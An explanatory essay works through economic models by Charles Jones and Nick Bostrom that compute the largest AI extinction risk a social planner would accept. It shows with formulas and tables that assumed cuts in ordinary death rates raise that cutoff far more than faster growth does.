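# How assumed cuts in death rates change the extinction risk that AI growth models tolerate

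## What do these models weigh, and where does the death rate enter?

A few economists and philosophers have modelled the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a gamble. AI could bring much faster economic growth and better medicine, but it also carries existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. In these models, existential risk means only the risk that everyone dies. The models compute the highest probability of extinction that the benefits could justify.

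Two works are central. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones judges the gamble by the welfare of everyone alive at each future date, including people not yet born. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the effects on people who exist now. Both find that the tolerable risk depends heavily on how far a successful AI would lower ordinary death rates, a figure that both assume.

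### A one-time gamble

Jones starts with a simple model in which society chooses how many years to run an AI that speeds up growth, while the danger builds up with every year of use. Ordinary deaths don't affect the answer in that model. They enter in his second model, where society either adopts the AI or does without it and carries on as before. If society adopts it, every human dies at once with probability δ; with probability 1 − δ, nobody dies of it and people enjoy its benefits. Bostrom's simplest model also offers two options, launching immediately or never.

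In Jones's model, forgoing AI carries no extinction risk of its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, dispute this assumption for static models in general. They argue that when some dangerous technology already exists, further development can also lower risk, because it brings protective technologies sooner and makes society rich enough to spend more on safety. If they are right, a model like Jones's overstates how safe it is to forgo AI.

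To compare the two options Jones uses a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who adds up the well-being of all and picks the option with the larger total. The planner needs a number for how good a year of life is for the person living it, which economists call utility. Welfare is the sum of utility over people and years, with later years usually counting for less. Expected welfare weights the welfare of each possible outcome by its probability. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero, so the branch in which everyone dies adds nothing to the sum, and the planner adopts the AI if

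U₀ < (1 − δ) · U₁

where U₀ is welfare without the AI and U₁ is welfare after the AI succeeds. The risk cutoff, which Jones writes δ*, is the value of δ at which the two sides are equal:

δ* = 1 − U₀/U₁

The planner uses the AI only if the extinction risk is below the cutoff. Suppose, for illustration, that success would make total welfare 25% larger. Then U₀/U₁ is 1/1.25, or 0.8, and the planner would accept any extinction risk up to 20%. The cutoff depends only on this ratio, so the size of today's population cancels out because it multiplies both totals.

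### A constant chance of dying

The death rate, m, is a person's chance per year of dying from ordinary causes. m₀ is the rate without the AI, and m₁ is the rate after the AI succeeds. Both authors assume for simplicity that the rate is the same at every age. A share e^(−mt) of any group is then still alive after t years, and adding up those shares over all future years gives a life expectancy of 1/m. Life expectancy is therefore 100 years at a death rate of 1% a year and 200 years at 0.5%.

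Jones uses a round 1% a year as the death rate without AI. This is somewhat generous, because it implies a life expectancy of 100 years, while American life expectancy at birth was 76.9 years in 2000. Bostrom starts from an average of 40 remaining years for people now alive, which corresponds to a rate of 2.5%. If AI succeeds, Jones considers the rate falling by half, and Bostrom considers it falling to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

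In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), the economists Robert Hall and Charles Jones also used a death rate that doesn't vary with age in their opening model, and called it "simple but unrealistic". Oddly, nobody ages under this assumption. If the death rate is 1% a year, a 70-year-old and a newborn can both expect to live another 100 years, and about 37% of people of any age will live longer than that (calculated as e⁻¹). The assumption lets the modeller represent everything medicine might do with a single number.

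### Why the death rate works like a discount rate

Discounting means giving future welfare less weight than present welfare. Pure time preference, ρ, is the rate at which the planner discounts welfare merely because it comes later. If ρ is 2% a year, a year of life 35 years from now counts about half as much as a year of life now.

A second reason a person's distant years count for less in an expected total is that the person may not live to see them. Bostrom warns against counting this twice. His model already includes a chance of dying, so his discount rate must represent only pure time preference. Mathematically, though, the death rate and the discount rate have the same effect. Time preference at rate ρ multiplies the value of a year t years away by e^(−ρt), the chance of surviving until then at death rate m multiplies it by e^(−mt), and the product is e^(−(ρ+m)t). Adding a percentage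 point to the death rate therefore reduces the expected value of the future exactly as much as adding a point to the discount rate.

Jones's planner also counts newcomers. Births at a yearly rate b increase the number of people enjoying life at each date, which lowers the combined rate to ρ − b + m. We can call the part of this rate that doesn't depend on deaths the net discount rate, r. In Jones's model, r is ρ − b, with a baseline value of 1%. Bostrom's model doesn't count newcomers, so r is just pure time preference.

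A steady stream of equally good years is then worth 1/(r + m) discounted years. If r and the death rate m are both 1%, that is 1/0.02, or 50 discounted years. Halving the death rate raises the total to 1/0.015, or about 67. Life expectancy doubles from 100 years to 200, but the discounted total rises by only a third because most of the added years are far in the future. With no net discounting, the total would also double. The value of a cut in death rates therefore depends on the net discount rate as well as the size of the cut.

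### What wealth can add to a year

The rest of the welfare sum is the quality of each year. Jones makes utility depend on consumption, c, the goods and services a person uses up in a year:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

The risk aversion parameter γ sets how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. At γ = 1, the utility formula becomes ū + log c, which rises ever more slowly but has no upper limit. When γ is above 1, utility approaches the constant ū as consumption grows but never exceeds it.

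If γ = 2 and today's average consumption in the United States is set to 1, utility in Jones's calibration is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption. A year at today's standard of living then has a utility of 6. Doubling consumption raises it to 6.5, and multiplying consumption by ten raises it to 6.9. Utility approaches 7 as consumption grows without limit, so the consumption gains from any technology could make a year of life at most one sixth better than it is now.

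The constant ū matters here because one of the outcomes is death, with utility fixed at zero. In most of economics it would make no difference, since adding the same amount to every option leaves the ranking unchanged. At γ = 2 the consumption term is −1/c, which is always negative, so without a positive constant the planner would rate every life as worse than death. The size of the constant determines how much better than death an ordinary year is, and the modeller needs evidence to set it.

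The evidence comes from what people pay for safety. Hall and Jones illustrate the arithmetic with costs. If it costs $2,000 to lower one person's chance of dying by one in a thousand, then saving one life on average means doing this for a thousand people, at a cost of $2 million. Applying the same multiplication to what people will pay or accept for small changes in risk gives the value of a statistical life. Jones takes a typical American figure of around $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live, or $250,000 per year of life. That is 6.25 times annual consumption per person, which is around $40,000, and Jones rounds the ratio to 6.

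This ratio is the value of a year of life, v = u(c)/(u′(c)·c). Dividing the utility of a year, u(c), by the utility of an extra unit of consumption, u′(c), converts it into goods, and dividing by c expresses it as a multiple of a year's consumption. At γ = 2 and today's consumption, v equals ū − 1, so a value of 6 requires ū = 7, the ceiling in the example above.

The figure of 6 for v is uncertain. Hall and Jones, surveying the estimates available in 2007, gave a range of about $2 million to $9 million for the value of a statistical life, and v varies in proportion to that value. At γ = 2, unlimited wealth can add at most 1/v of the present worth of a year of life, which is a sixth if v is 6 and a third if v is 3 (a calculation). Wealth can therefore add proportionally less when people already value life highly relative to what they consume. The value of a year of life, as a multiple of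 yearly consumption, also rises as people get richer. If γ is 2 and v is 6 today, that multiple is 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's. A society with twice today's consumption would value a year of life at 13 times its own yearly consumption (a calculation), and would be more reluctant to risk lives for a further rise in income.

### Richer lives and longer lives

If consumption settled at a constant level, welfare per head of the initial population would be

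u(c)/(r + m)

A successful AI can raise this fraction by making people richer or by making them live longer. Greater wealth raises the numerator, but with γ = 2 it can only go from 6 to 7. Longer lives lower the denominator, and the fraction grows without limit as r + m approaches zero. Hall and Jones illustrate the intuition by asking whether someone who is growing older and richer would rather have a third car and more clothes or another year of life. Further purchases within a year are worth less and less, while an extra year of life adds that year's first and most valuable consumption.

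Jones describes mortality gains as "in the same units" as existential risk. His planner counts a death from AI and a death from heart disease as the same loss, the utility of the years the person would have had. Someone with a 1% yearly risk of extinction and a 1% yearly risk of ordinary death has the same survival prospects as someone with a 0.5% risk of the first and a 1.5% risk of the second. Notes on a 2023 talk by Jones, published by the Princeton lecture series Markus' Academy, summarize the trade-off as "lives vs lives" rather than "lives vs consumption".

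The model needs a separate parameter for longer lives because faster growth in the model doesn't lower the death rate. Even when Jones considers a singularity, in which consumption becomes infinite, m doesn't change. He thinks that an AI able to raise growth to 10% a year would surely also produce innovations that reduce mortality, but this is a judgement about technology that he adds to the model by choosing a lower value of m₁. Anyone using the model can therefore pair any growth rate with any death rate. Bostrom's simplest model has the same two parts, but with a quality weight for each year of life instead of utility from consumption. This weight has no upper limit, so better years could in principle add as much value as additional ones.

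### Where the approach comes from

The idea that survival becomes relatively more valuable as people get richer comes from research on health care. Hall and Jones wanted to explain why the share of its resources that the United States devotes to health rose from 5.2% in 1950 to 15.4% in 2000. They argued that a society should spend a growing share on health if its members tire of extra goods faster than of extra years, and their projections typically put the best share above 30% by the middle of this century. Jones applied the argument to dangerous inventions in *Life and Growth* (2013; final version 2016). In its opening model, which he likens to Russian roulette, each generation decides whether to do research that will probably raise its consumption but may kill it. With γ at 1 or above, people eventually become rich enough to stop the research. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019 draft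 of a 2020 working paper), Aschenbrenner replaced the individual's chance of dying with a danger to humanity as a whole, which increases with total consumption and decreases with total spending on safety. He concluded that the present may be a "time of perils", in which people can already build catastrophic technologies but are not yet wealthy enough to pay much for protection. *The A.I. Dilemma* combines the two lines of research by modelling a single technology that may end all lives or lengthen them. Hall and Jones derived death rates from health spending, using a relationship they estimated from American data for 1950 to 2000, and *Life and Growth* also made mortality depend on what society spends to reduce it. In the AI models, the modeller chooses the lower death rate instead of deriving it from spending or research.

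## How far does halving the death rate move the cutoff in Jones's model?

Jones finds that a planner with risk aversion (γ) of 2 would accept an extinction risk of up to 4.9% for an AI that only speeds up growth. If the AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff rises to 29.0%. Both figures come from a formula short enough to work through by hand.

### The formula and its inputs

In Jones's second model consumption grows at a steady yearly rate, g. With today's consumption set to 1, welfare per head of the initial population is

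U(g, m) = ū/(r + m) − [1/(γ − 1)] · 1/(r + m + (γ − 1)g)

The first term is the welfare people would have if they lived every year at the utility ceiling, ū. The second subtracts the welfare they miss because their consumption is finite. At γ = 2, a year's shortfall from the ceiling is 1/c, which shrinks at rate g as consumption grows, so growth acts on the shortfall like an extra discount rate. Faster growth can shrink the second term to zero but doesn't change the first. A lower death rate increases the first term, which is much larger than the second when γ is 2 or 3.

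Adopting the AI changes growth from g₀ to g₁ and the death rate from m₀ to m₁, so the cutoff becomes

δ* = 1 − U(g₀, m₀)/U(g₁, m₁)

Jones assumes that without the AI, growth is 2% a year, the American average over the past 150 years, and the death rate is 1%. With the AI, growth is either 10% a year or infinite (an immediate singularity), and the death rate either stays at 1% or falls to 0.5%. He sets the net discount rate at 1%. He also sets the value of a year of life at 6 times yearly consumption, which makes the ceiling ū 7 for γ = 2 and 6.5 for γ = 3. For a case close to logarithmic utility, he uses γ = 1.01 rather than 1, because the formula divides by γ − 1, and ū is then 106.

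Jones assumes a generous growth rate of 10% a year to give "the benefit of the doubt" to the possibility that AI is incredibly useful. In his first model he also had to assume a yearly extinction risk, and he calls the values he tried, 1% and 2%, "completely made up". The second model doesn't require an estimate of the risk. It produces a threshold that readers can compare with whatever estimate they find credible.

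Jones reports these cutoffs:

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth, death rate stays at 1% | 10% growth, death rate falls to 0.5% | Infinite growth, death rate stays at 1% | Infinite growth, death rate falls to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, halving the death rate raises the cutoff far more than any amount of growth does. At γ = 2, going from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises the cutoff by about two percentage points, to 7.1%, if the death rate stays the same. Halving the death rate raises it by 24 points.

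### The calculation at γ = 2

With γ = 2, the formula is 7/(r + m) − 1/(r + m + g). Putting in Jones's inputs gives:

- Without the AI: 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 350 − 25 = 325
- With 10% growth only: 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7
- With 10% growth and half the death rate: 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 = 466.7 − 8.7 = 458.0

The cutoff for growth alone is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Halving the death rate raises it to 1 − 325/458.0, or 29.0%. At that risk, the planner has a 71.0% chance of getting 458.0, for an average of 325, the same as without the AI.

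Dividing these totals by 6, the utility of a year at today's standard of living, converts them into discounted years at that standard. The future without AI is worth about 54 such years. Fivefold growth adds fewer than three, because it removes only two thirds of an already small shortfall. Growth and the lower death rate together add about 22 (all calculations).

### How much comes from growth and how much from health

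Jones's table has no column for an AI that improves health and leaves growth at 2%, but the cutoffs for that case can be calculated from the formula. At γ = 2, welfare would be 7/0.015 − 1/0.035 = 438.1, and the cutoff would be 1 − 325/438.1 = 25.8%. The middle column below shows the cutoff for each value of γ, beside Jones's figures for 10% growth.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Growth alone | Health alone (calculation) | Both |
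|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 28.3% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 25.8% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 25.4% | 26.5% |

At γ = 2, the health gain alone justifies about five times as much risk as the growth gain alone, and at γ = 3, about thirteen times as much. Most of the 29.0% would therefore remain if AI improved health but had no effect on the economy.

The two separate cutoffs add up to more than the joint one because a better future also makes extinction a greater loss. Once people can expect long lives, the same improvement in living standards justifies less additional risk. At γ = 2, growth alone raises the cutoff by 4.9 points, but it adds only 3.2 points on top of the health gain.

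The figures for health alone barely change with γ. If consumption never grew, they would be exactly 25% in every row, since halving the death rate reduces r + m from 2% to 1.5%, and 1 − 1.5/2 is 0.25. They are slightly above 25% because Jones assumes 2% growth even without AI, which makes later years somewhat better than earlier ones, and people who live longer see more of those later years.

### What "in the same units" means

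Jones attributes the large effect to lower mortality and extinction risk being in the same units, while consumption "gets filtered through a bounded utility function". Halving the death rate raises a person's expected discounted years from 50 to about 67, and a 25% extinction risk cuts that back to 50. The value of a year of life multiplies both sides of this comparison and cancels out, so the planner breaks even at 25% whatever that value is. But to compare income gains with deaths, the planner must first decide how much better a richer year is, and with γ at 2 or 3 it can't be much better.

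Uncertainty about the value of a year of life, v, matters much less if the AI also improves health. At γ = 2, using a v of 3 instead of 6 raises the cutoff from 4.9% to 8.7% when AI only increases growth, but only from 29.0% to 32.2% when it also halves the death rate (calculations).

Differences in income have a similar effect. Jones points out that poor people gain more from extra consumption, so they should accept more risk for growth. If everyone faces the same growth and death rates, someone at half the average American consumption would accept a 10.0% extinction risk for growth alone, and someone at twice the average only 2.4%. If the death rate also halves, they would accept 33.2% and 27.0% (calculations with γ = 2). The second pair of figures is proportionally closer because income affects the value of extra consumption far more than the value of living longer.

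In the table, cutting the yearly death rate by half a percentage point offsets about 25 points of one-time extinction risk, because the lower rate applies in every later year. The two therefore don't trade one for one, even though they share a unit. Everyone faces the extinction risk at the start, while the lower death rate saves lives gradually. If the planner accepts a risk of exactly 29.0%, an individual is less likely to be alive at any date in the first 69 years than without the AI, and more likely only after that (calculated from the point at which 0.71 · e^(−0.005t) equals e^(−0.01t)). At γ = 2, the added years of life that offset the risk are mostly in the distant future.

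The common unit also depends on treating a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would not accept this.

### Why near-logarithmic utility changes the balance

In the row for γ = 1.01, growth alone justifies more risk than health alone because today's utility is far below its ceiling. Today's utility is 6 whether γ is 1.01 or 2, but the ceiling is 106 at γ = 1.01 and 7 at γ = 2. At γ = 1.01, people therefore almost always have more to gain from getting richer.

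After a century of 2% growth, consumption would be about 7 times today's level, and after a century of 10% growth it would be about 22,000 times. At γ = 2, a year of life then has a utility of 6.9 with 2% growth and 7.0 with 10% growth, an improvement of 2%. At γ = 1.01, the utilities are 8.0 and 15.5, so the faster-growing world is nearly twice as good to live in (calculations).

This is close to the result of Jones's first model in the case where utility is exactly logarithmic. If each year of running the AI brings 10% growth and a 1% extinction risk, the planner in that case runs it for 40 years. By then consumption has risen 55-fold, and the cumulative extinction risk is one in three. With γ = 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, at a cumulative risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, even the planner with logarithmic utility does best never to start.

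With near-logarithmic utility, infinite growth would take everyone to the utility ceiling of 106 at once, and the planner would accept a 93.4% chance of extinction to get it. At γ = 1 or below, utility has no ceiling, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this "unappealing" and notes that much of economics uses γ above 1 instead.

Halving the death rate raises the cutoff only from 93.4% to 95.1%, but it lowers the chance of survival the planner requires by a quarter, from 6.6% to 4.9%. With infinite growth, the reduction is exactly a quarter at every value of γ above 1 (a calculation). When γ is 2, the required chance of survival falls from 92.9% to 69.6%, a much larger change in percentage points.

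The choice of γ therefore matters more when AI brings only growth. Jones's cutoffs then range from 1.9% to 35.0%, a factor of more than 18. If AI also halves the death rate, they range from 26.5% to 57.2%, a factor of about two. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), Jones worries that the entrepreneurs building AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. His table suggests that the two groups would disagree most about an AI that raised incomes but didn't improve health.

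Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similarly cautious result for growth. They compare welfare across futures in which AI takes over the main decisions from humans and, in some cases, humanity goes extinct. At a degree of risk aversion they consider realistic, their planner would pay heavily to prevent extinction, and might prefer not to develop the AI at all if some extinction risk is unavoidable. They report that only unbounded utility can overturn this, but in Jones's model a lower death rate can also make a large risk acceptable, even with bounded utility.

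Philip Trammell has objected to the fixed ceiling, as Tom Houlden reports in *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024), a forum post that explains and extends Jones's paper. New medicines, foods and electronics keep appearing, so someone with unlimited wealth today can probably live better than someone with unlimited wealth could a thousand years ago. If so, the ceiling rises as people invent things, and an AI that sped up invention might raise it further.

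The cutoff for growth is very sensitive to whether AI raises the ceiling on utility. Suppose γ is 2 and the AI immediately raises the ceiling from 7 to 8, while the death rate stays at 1%. Welfare with the AI is then 8/0.02 − 1/0.12, or 391.7, and the cutoff is 17.0%, compared with 4.9% if the ceiling stays at 7. If the death rate also halves, the cutoff is 38.1%, compared with 29.0% if the ceiling stays at 7 (calculations). Jones's finding that health matters far more than growth thus depends on the assumption that AI gives people more consumption but no new ways to benefit from it.

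### From the working paper to the published article

All the cutoffs in Jones's table come from the working paper of November 2023. Its welfare function adds up the utility of everyone alive at each date, so births and deaths matter only through their difference, the rate of population growth. Longer lives therefore count only because they make the population larger. An AI that left mortality alone but raised the birth rate by half a percentage point would have the same cutoffs as one that halved the death rate. If people responded to longer lives by having fewer children, so that the population grew no faster than before, the health benefit would disappear from the sum and the cutoff at γ = 2 would fall back from 29.0% to 4.9%. Both results follow from the formula.

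Jones acknowledges part of this problem, noting that because he holds the birth rate constant, lower mortality means permanently faster population growth. He responds with a second example, in which the number of births each year is fixed and everyone lives to the same age. Longer lives still justify a large extinction risk in that example.

The welfare function in *The AI Dilemma* seems to have changed between the working paper and the journal version (Jones, 2024), though the abstract is almost the same. Houlden's post dates from April 2024, when a revised version was circulating as a Stanford research paper. By his account, the planner in that version first calculates each person's lifetime welfare, discounting later years by the person's own impatience and chance of dying. The planner then adds up this welfare across generations, using a separate social discount rate for people born later.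 This lets a society choose not to discount future generations while still respecting that individuals discount their own old age.

Under this approach, a longer life has value because the person living it benefits, whether or not the population grows faster. Houlden gives an example in which AI brings a singularity and raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200, while individuals discount their own future at 1% a year. In this case, the planner should use the AI if the extinction risk is below 25%. He uses the example to explain intuitively why the revised cutoffs seem to approach 25% at higher risk aversion.

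The change probably lowered the cutoffs slightly. For growth alone, the working paper gives a cutoff of 4.9% at γ = 2 and 1.9% at γ = 3. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025), a set of lecture slides that draws on the published article, gives "2% or less" for both. For halved mortality at γ = 3, the slides give 25%, compared with 26.5% in the working paper. The slides round their numbers, but rounding doesn't explain the drop from 4.9% to 2% or less.

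A rough reconstruction points the same way. Assume a fixed number of births each year, count only people born from now on, and set both the individual and the social discount rate at 1%. At γ = 2, total welfare is then

7/[(0.01 + m) · 0.01] − 1/[(0.01 + m + g) · (0.01 + g)]

The total is 34,167 without the AI, 34,924 with 10% growth, and 46,588 with 10% growth and half the death rate. The cutoff is therefore 2.2% for growth alone and 26.7% with the lower death rate added, compared with 4.9% and 29.0% in the working paper. At γ = 3 the same method gives 0.5% and 25.4% (all figures except the working paper's are calculated here). The cutoff for growth falls because more of the total now belongs to people born far in the future, whom ordinary 2% growth would have made rich anyway. The health gain keeps almost all its value because every generation benefits from it equally.

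The revision barely changes the main result, since an AI that halves the death rate still justifies an extinction risk of about 25%. It has more effect on how the cutoff depends on the planner's concern for future generations. In the working paper, the cutoff for a halved death rate rises above 90% when the planner hardly discounts the future. In the slides, it stays at about 25% even with a social discount rate of zero, because that rate now scales the value of future generations equally with and without the AI.

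## How does the cutoff respond to the size of the cut and to the discount rate?

Jones reports cutoffs for only two death rates with AI, 1% and 0.5%, but his formula works for any rate. Without consumption gains, it reduces to a short rule that explains most of how the cutoff changes.

### The rule for health gains alone

Suppose a successful AI lowers the death rate and changes nothing else, and consumption stays at today's level with or without it. Every year of life then has the same utility, u, and welfare per head of the initial population is u/(r + m). Dividing one total by the other cancels u, which leaves

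δ* = 1 − (r + m₁)/(r + m₀) = (m₀ − m₁)/(r + m₀)

If s is the proportional cut, so that m₀ − m₁ = s · m₀, this becomes

δ* = s · m₀/(m₀ + r)

The cutoff is the proportional cut in the death rate multiplied by m₀/(m₀ + r), the share of discounting that comes from the chance of dying. In Jones's baseline, m₀ and r are both 1%, so that share is half. An AI that halves the death rate therefore removes a quarter of all discounting, and the cutoff is 25%.

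If the discount rate r is zero, later years count for less only because people may die before reaching them, and the cutoff equals the proportional cut in the death rate. A planner would then accept an extinction risk of up to 10% for a 10% cut and up to 50% for a halving, since halving the death rate doubles life expectancy, which exactly offsets a 50% chance of immediate death. Any positive discount rate makes the cutoff smaller than the proportional cut.

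The rule assumes that the lower death rate applies from the day society adopts the AI and lasts for ever.

### From a small cut to no deaths at all

The table compares the rule with Jones's full formula, for a risk aversion (γ) of 2, a net discount rate of 1% and growth of 10% a year with AI. All figures except Jones's own 4.9% and 29.0% are calculations.

| Cut in the death rate | Death rate with AI | Life expectancy with AI | Cutoff, health alone (rule) | Cutoff, health and 10% growth |
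|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 100 years | 0% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 111 years | 5.0% | 9.7% |
| 25% | 0.75% | 133 years | 12.5% | 17.0% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 200 years | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| 75% | 0.25% | 400 years | 37.5% | 41.0% |
| 100% | 0% | unlimited | 50.0% | 53.0% |

For a cut of 25%, for example, welfare with the AI is 7/0.0175 − 1/0.1175, or 391.5. Welfare without it is 325, as before, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/391.5, or 17.0%.

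The tolerable risk in the last column rises almost linearly, by about 5 percentage points for each 10% off the death rate. Even a 10% cut, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 111, doubles the risk that the planner would accept for growth alone. With growth held at 2%, lowering the death rate by a little over 9% is worth as much to the planner as raising growth from 2% to 10% forever.

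Risk aversion (γ) changes the cutoff with no health gain much more than it changes how fast the cutoff rises as the death rate falls. With γ at 1.01, the cutoff rises from 35.0% with no health gain to 76.8% with no deaths. With γ at 3, it rises from 1.9% to 51.1%. The blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) puts people's measured risk aversion at around 1.5, which gives a range of 10.3% to 56.5%. In all these cases, each 10% off the death rate adds between 4 and 5 percentage points to the cutoff (calculations).

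The cutoff rises in a straight line with the cut in the death rate, but added years of life expectancy raise it by quickly diminishing amounts. Raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200 adds 24 points to the cutoff, and going from 200 years to an unlimited lifespan adds only another 24. An increase from 1,000 years to 10,000 adds about 4 points, from 48.2% to 52.5%. With a 1% net discount rate, then, the cutoff is fairly insensitive to how long the longest imagined lifespans are. It is much more sensitive to whether AI would cut the death rate by a quarter or by three quarters, which moves it from 17% to 41%.

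Uncertainty about the size of the cut raises the cutoff. Suppose the planner thinks that AI, if it doesn't kill everyone, is equally likely to leave the death rate at 1% or to abolish ordinary deaths. The average cut is 50%, but the cutoff is 37%, compared with 29% when a 50% cut is certain. The cutoff is higher because expected welfare is higher: the average of the two outcomes (341.7 and 690.9) is 516.3, while a certain halving gives 458.0. Averaging the two outcomes' cutoffs, 4.9% and 53.0%, would miss this effect and give 29% again (calculations).

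Reading the table from right to left gives the health gain that would justify a given risk. At a 10% extinction risk, the planner would adopt the AI only if it lowered the death rate by at least 11%. At 50%, the AI would have to prevent about 94% of ordinary deaths, and above 53.0% no improvement in health would be enough. harsimony collected published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe and found a median of 25%. If that were the risk of extinction, the AI would have to lower the death rate by at least 42% (calculations). People who agree about the risk could therefore still disagree about whether to adopt the AI, because they expect it to lower the death rate by different amounts.

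### How the discount rate scales the result

The next table shows how the cutoff changes with the net discount rate when the death rate starts at 1%. The last two columns use the full formula with γ at 2. All figures except Jones's baseline figures are calculations.

| Net discount rate (r) | Death rate halved, health alone | No ordinary deaths, health alone | 10% growth alone | 10% growth and death rate halved |
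|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 100% | 3.5% | 52.1% |
| 0.5% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 4.3% | 36.6% |
| 1% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 2% | 16.7% | 33.3% | 5.5% | 21.6% |
| 3% | 12.5% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 17.8% |

At a discount rate of 3%, halving the death rate still doubles life expectancy, but it raises the expected number of discounted years only from 25 to 28.6. At this rate, a planner would accept half the extinction risk that Jones's baseline planner would accept for the same medical progress.

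A planner who doesn't discount the future would accept any risk short of certain extinction for an AI that abolished ordinary deaths, because every survivor could then expect to live for ever. Bounded utility rules out this result for gains in wealth, but it doesn't limit how many years a person can live.

When growth is the only benefit, the discount rate has the opposite effect. Going from 0% to 3% raises the cutoff, but only by about two percentage points. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually make people rich anyway, so the advantage of fast growth comes early, and a higher discount rate gives the early years more weight.

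Which discount rate is reasonable depends on what it represents. Houlden suggests that 2% to 4% is roughly in line with official practice, citing 2% in the United States and 3.5% in Britain for the first 30 years of a project, while people who give great weight to the distant future would choose less than 1%. Official rates are a poor guide to r, however. Governments apply them to money, and a common reason for discounting money is that people will be richer later and value it less. Jones's utility function already accounts for that, and his r also subtracts the birth rate. The appropriate r is therefore probably lower than the official rate.

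Houlden also points out that a constant yearly risk of extinction from causes other than AI has the same effect as discounting. If wars or pandemics carried a 0.5% yearly chance of ending humanity, with or without AI, the effective r would rise from 1% to 1.5%, and the cutoff for halving the death rate would fall from 25% to 20%. If AI eliminated that risk and also halved the ordinary death rate, the combined discount and death rate would drop from 2.5% to 1.5%, and the cutoff would be 40% (calculations).

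### Where the death rate starts

With a positive net discount rate, the same proportional cut justifies a larger extinction risk when the starting death rate is higher. At a net discount rate of 1%, halving the death rate justifies a risk of 25% if it starts at 1%, 28% if it starts at 1.3% (which matches American life expectancy), and 36% if it starts at 2.5% (which Bostrom's 40 remaining years imply). The cutoff rises because deaths make up more of the combined death and discount rate, from half at a 1% death rate to five sevenths at 2.5%. Without discounting, a halving justifies a 50% risk from any starting rate (calculations).

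Each successive halving of the death rate therefore justifies a smaller extinction risk. Going from 1% to 0.5% justifies a 25% risk, the next halving 16.7%, and the one after that 10%.

This helps answer harsimony's open question about what happens to a society that applies such cutoffs at several turning points. Under the rule for health alone, accepting the cutoff risk for each of several cuts leaves the same chance of survival as accepting it once for the combined cut. Three halvings of the death rate leave a survival chance of 0.75 × 0.833 × 0.9, or 56%. A single cut of seven eighths has a cutoff of 44%, which also leaves 56%. Because the whole series can at most remove all ordinary deaths, the total risk that a society accepts for its health stays below 50% if r is 1%.

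There is no such limit if the planner doesn't discount. Each halving of the death rate then justifies another 50% risk of extinction, and humanity would have about one chance in a thousand of surviving ten such risks (all calculations).

### Why patience can raise the cutoff

People who care about the distant future often conclude that humanity should take very few risks with it. Jones finds that his model supports this conclusion only if AI has no effect on death rates. He lowers the net discount rate from 1% to −0.45% and calculates the cutoffs for an immediate singularity:

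| Risk aversion (γ) | r = 1%, death rate stays at 1% | r = 1%, death rate falls to 0.5% | r = −0.45%, death rate stays at 1% | r = −0.45%, death rate falls to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93.4% | 95.1% | 91.0% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 30.4% | 3.1% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 26.9% | 0.9% | 91.0% |

At γ = 2, the cutoff falls from 7.1% to 3.1% without health gains, but rises from 30.4% to 91.2% with a halved death rate. Jones reports nearly the same results for 10% growth.

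The net discount rate, r, is negative when the birth rate exceeds the planner's time preference. With a time preference of 1% and a birth rate of 1.45%, for example, r is −0.45%. The combined rate, r + m, must stay above zero or the discounted sum becomes infinite. Jones chose −0.45% to keep the combined rate just above zero, at 0.55% without the AI and 0.05% with it.

harsimony reproduced the finding that patient societies accept more risk. One intuitive way to understand this is to compare what the AI adds with what extinction would take away.

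Without health gains, the singularity brings everyone to the utility ceiling immediately instead of gradually. At γ = 2 in Jones's baseline, this adds 25 units of welfare, and a successful future is worth 350, so the cutoff is 25/350, or 7.1%. When r falls to −0.45%, the gain rises to 39 units because the planner gives more weight to the middle-distant years, when people without AI would still be below the ceiling. But the value of a successful future rises to 1,273, so the cutoff falls to 39/1,273, or 3.1% (calculations). As the combined rate approaches zero, the value at stake grows without limit while the gain stays finite, so the cutoff goes to zero. Jones likens this to the argument in William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which urges people to give much more weight to later generations.

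A lower death rate is different because ordinary progress never matches it in the model. The death rate without AI stays at 1% for ever, so the advantage of a lower one grows with time. If the AI cut the rate by half a point, there would be 1.6 people alive after a century for every person alive without it, 12 after 500 years and nearly 150 after 1,000 years. This gap matters little to an impatient planner, but at r = −0.45% it dominates the comparison, and the successful future is worth 14,000 units against 1,234 without the AI (calculations).

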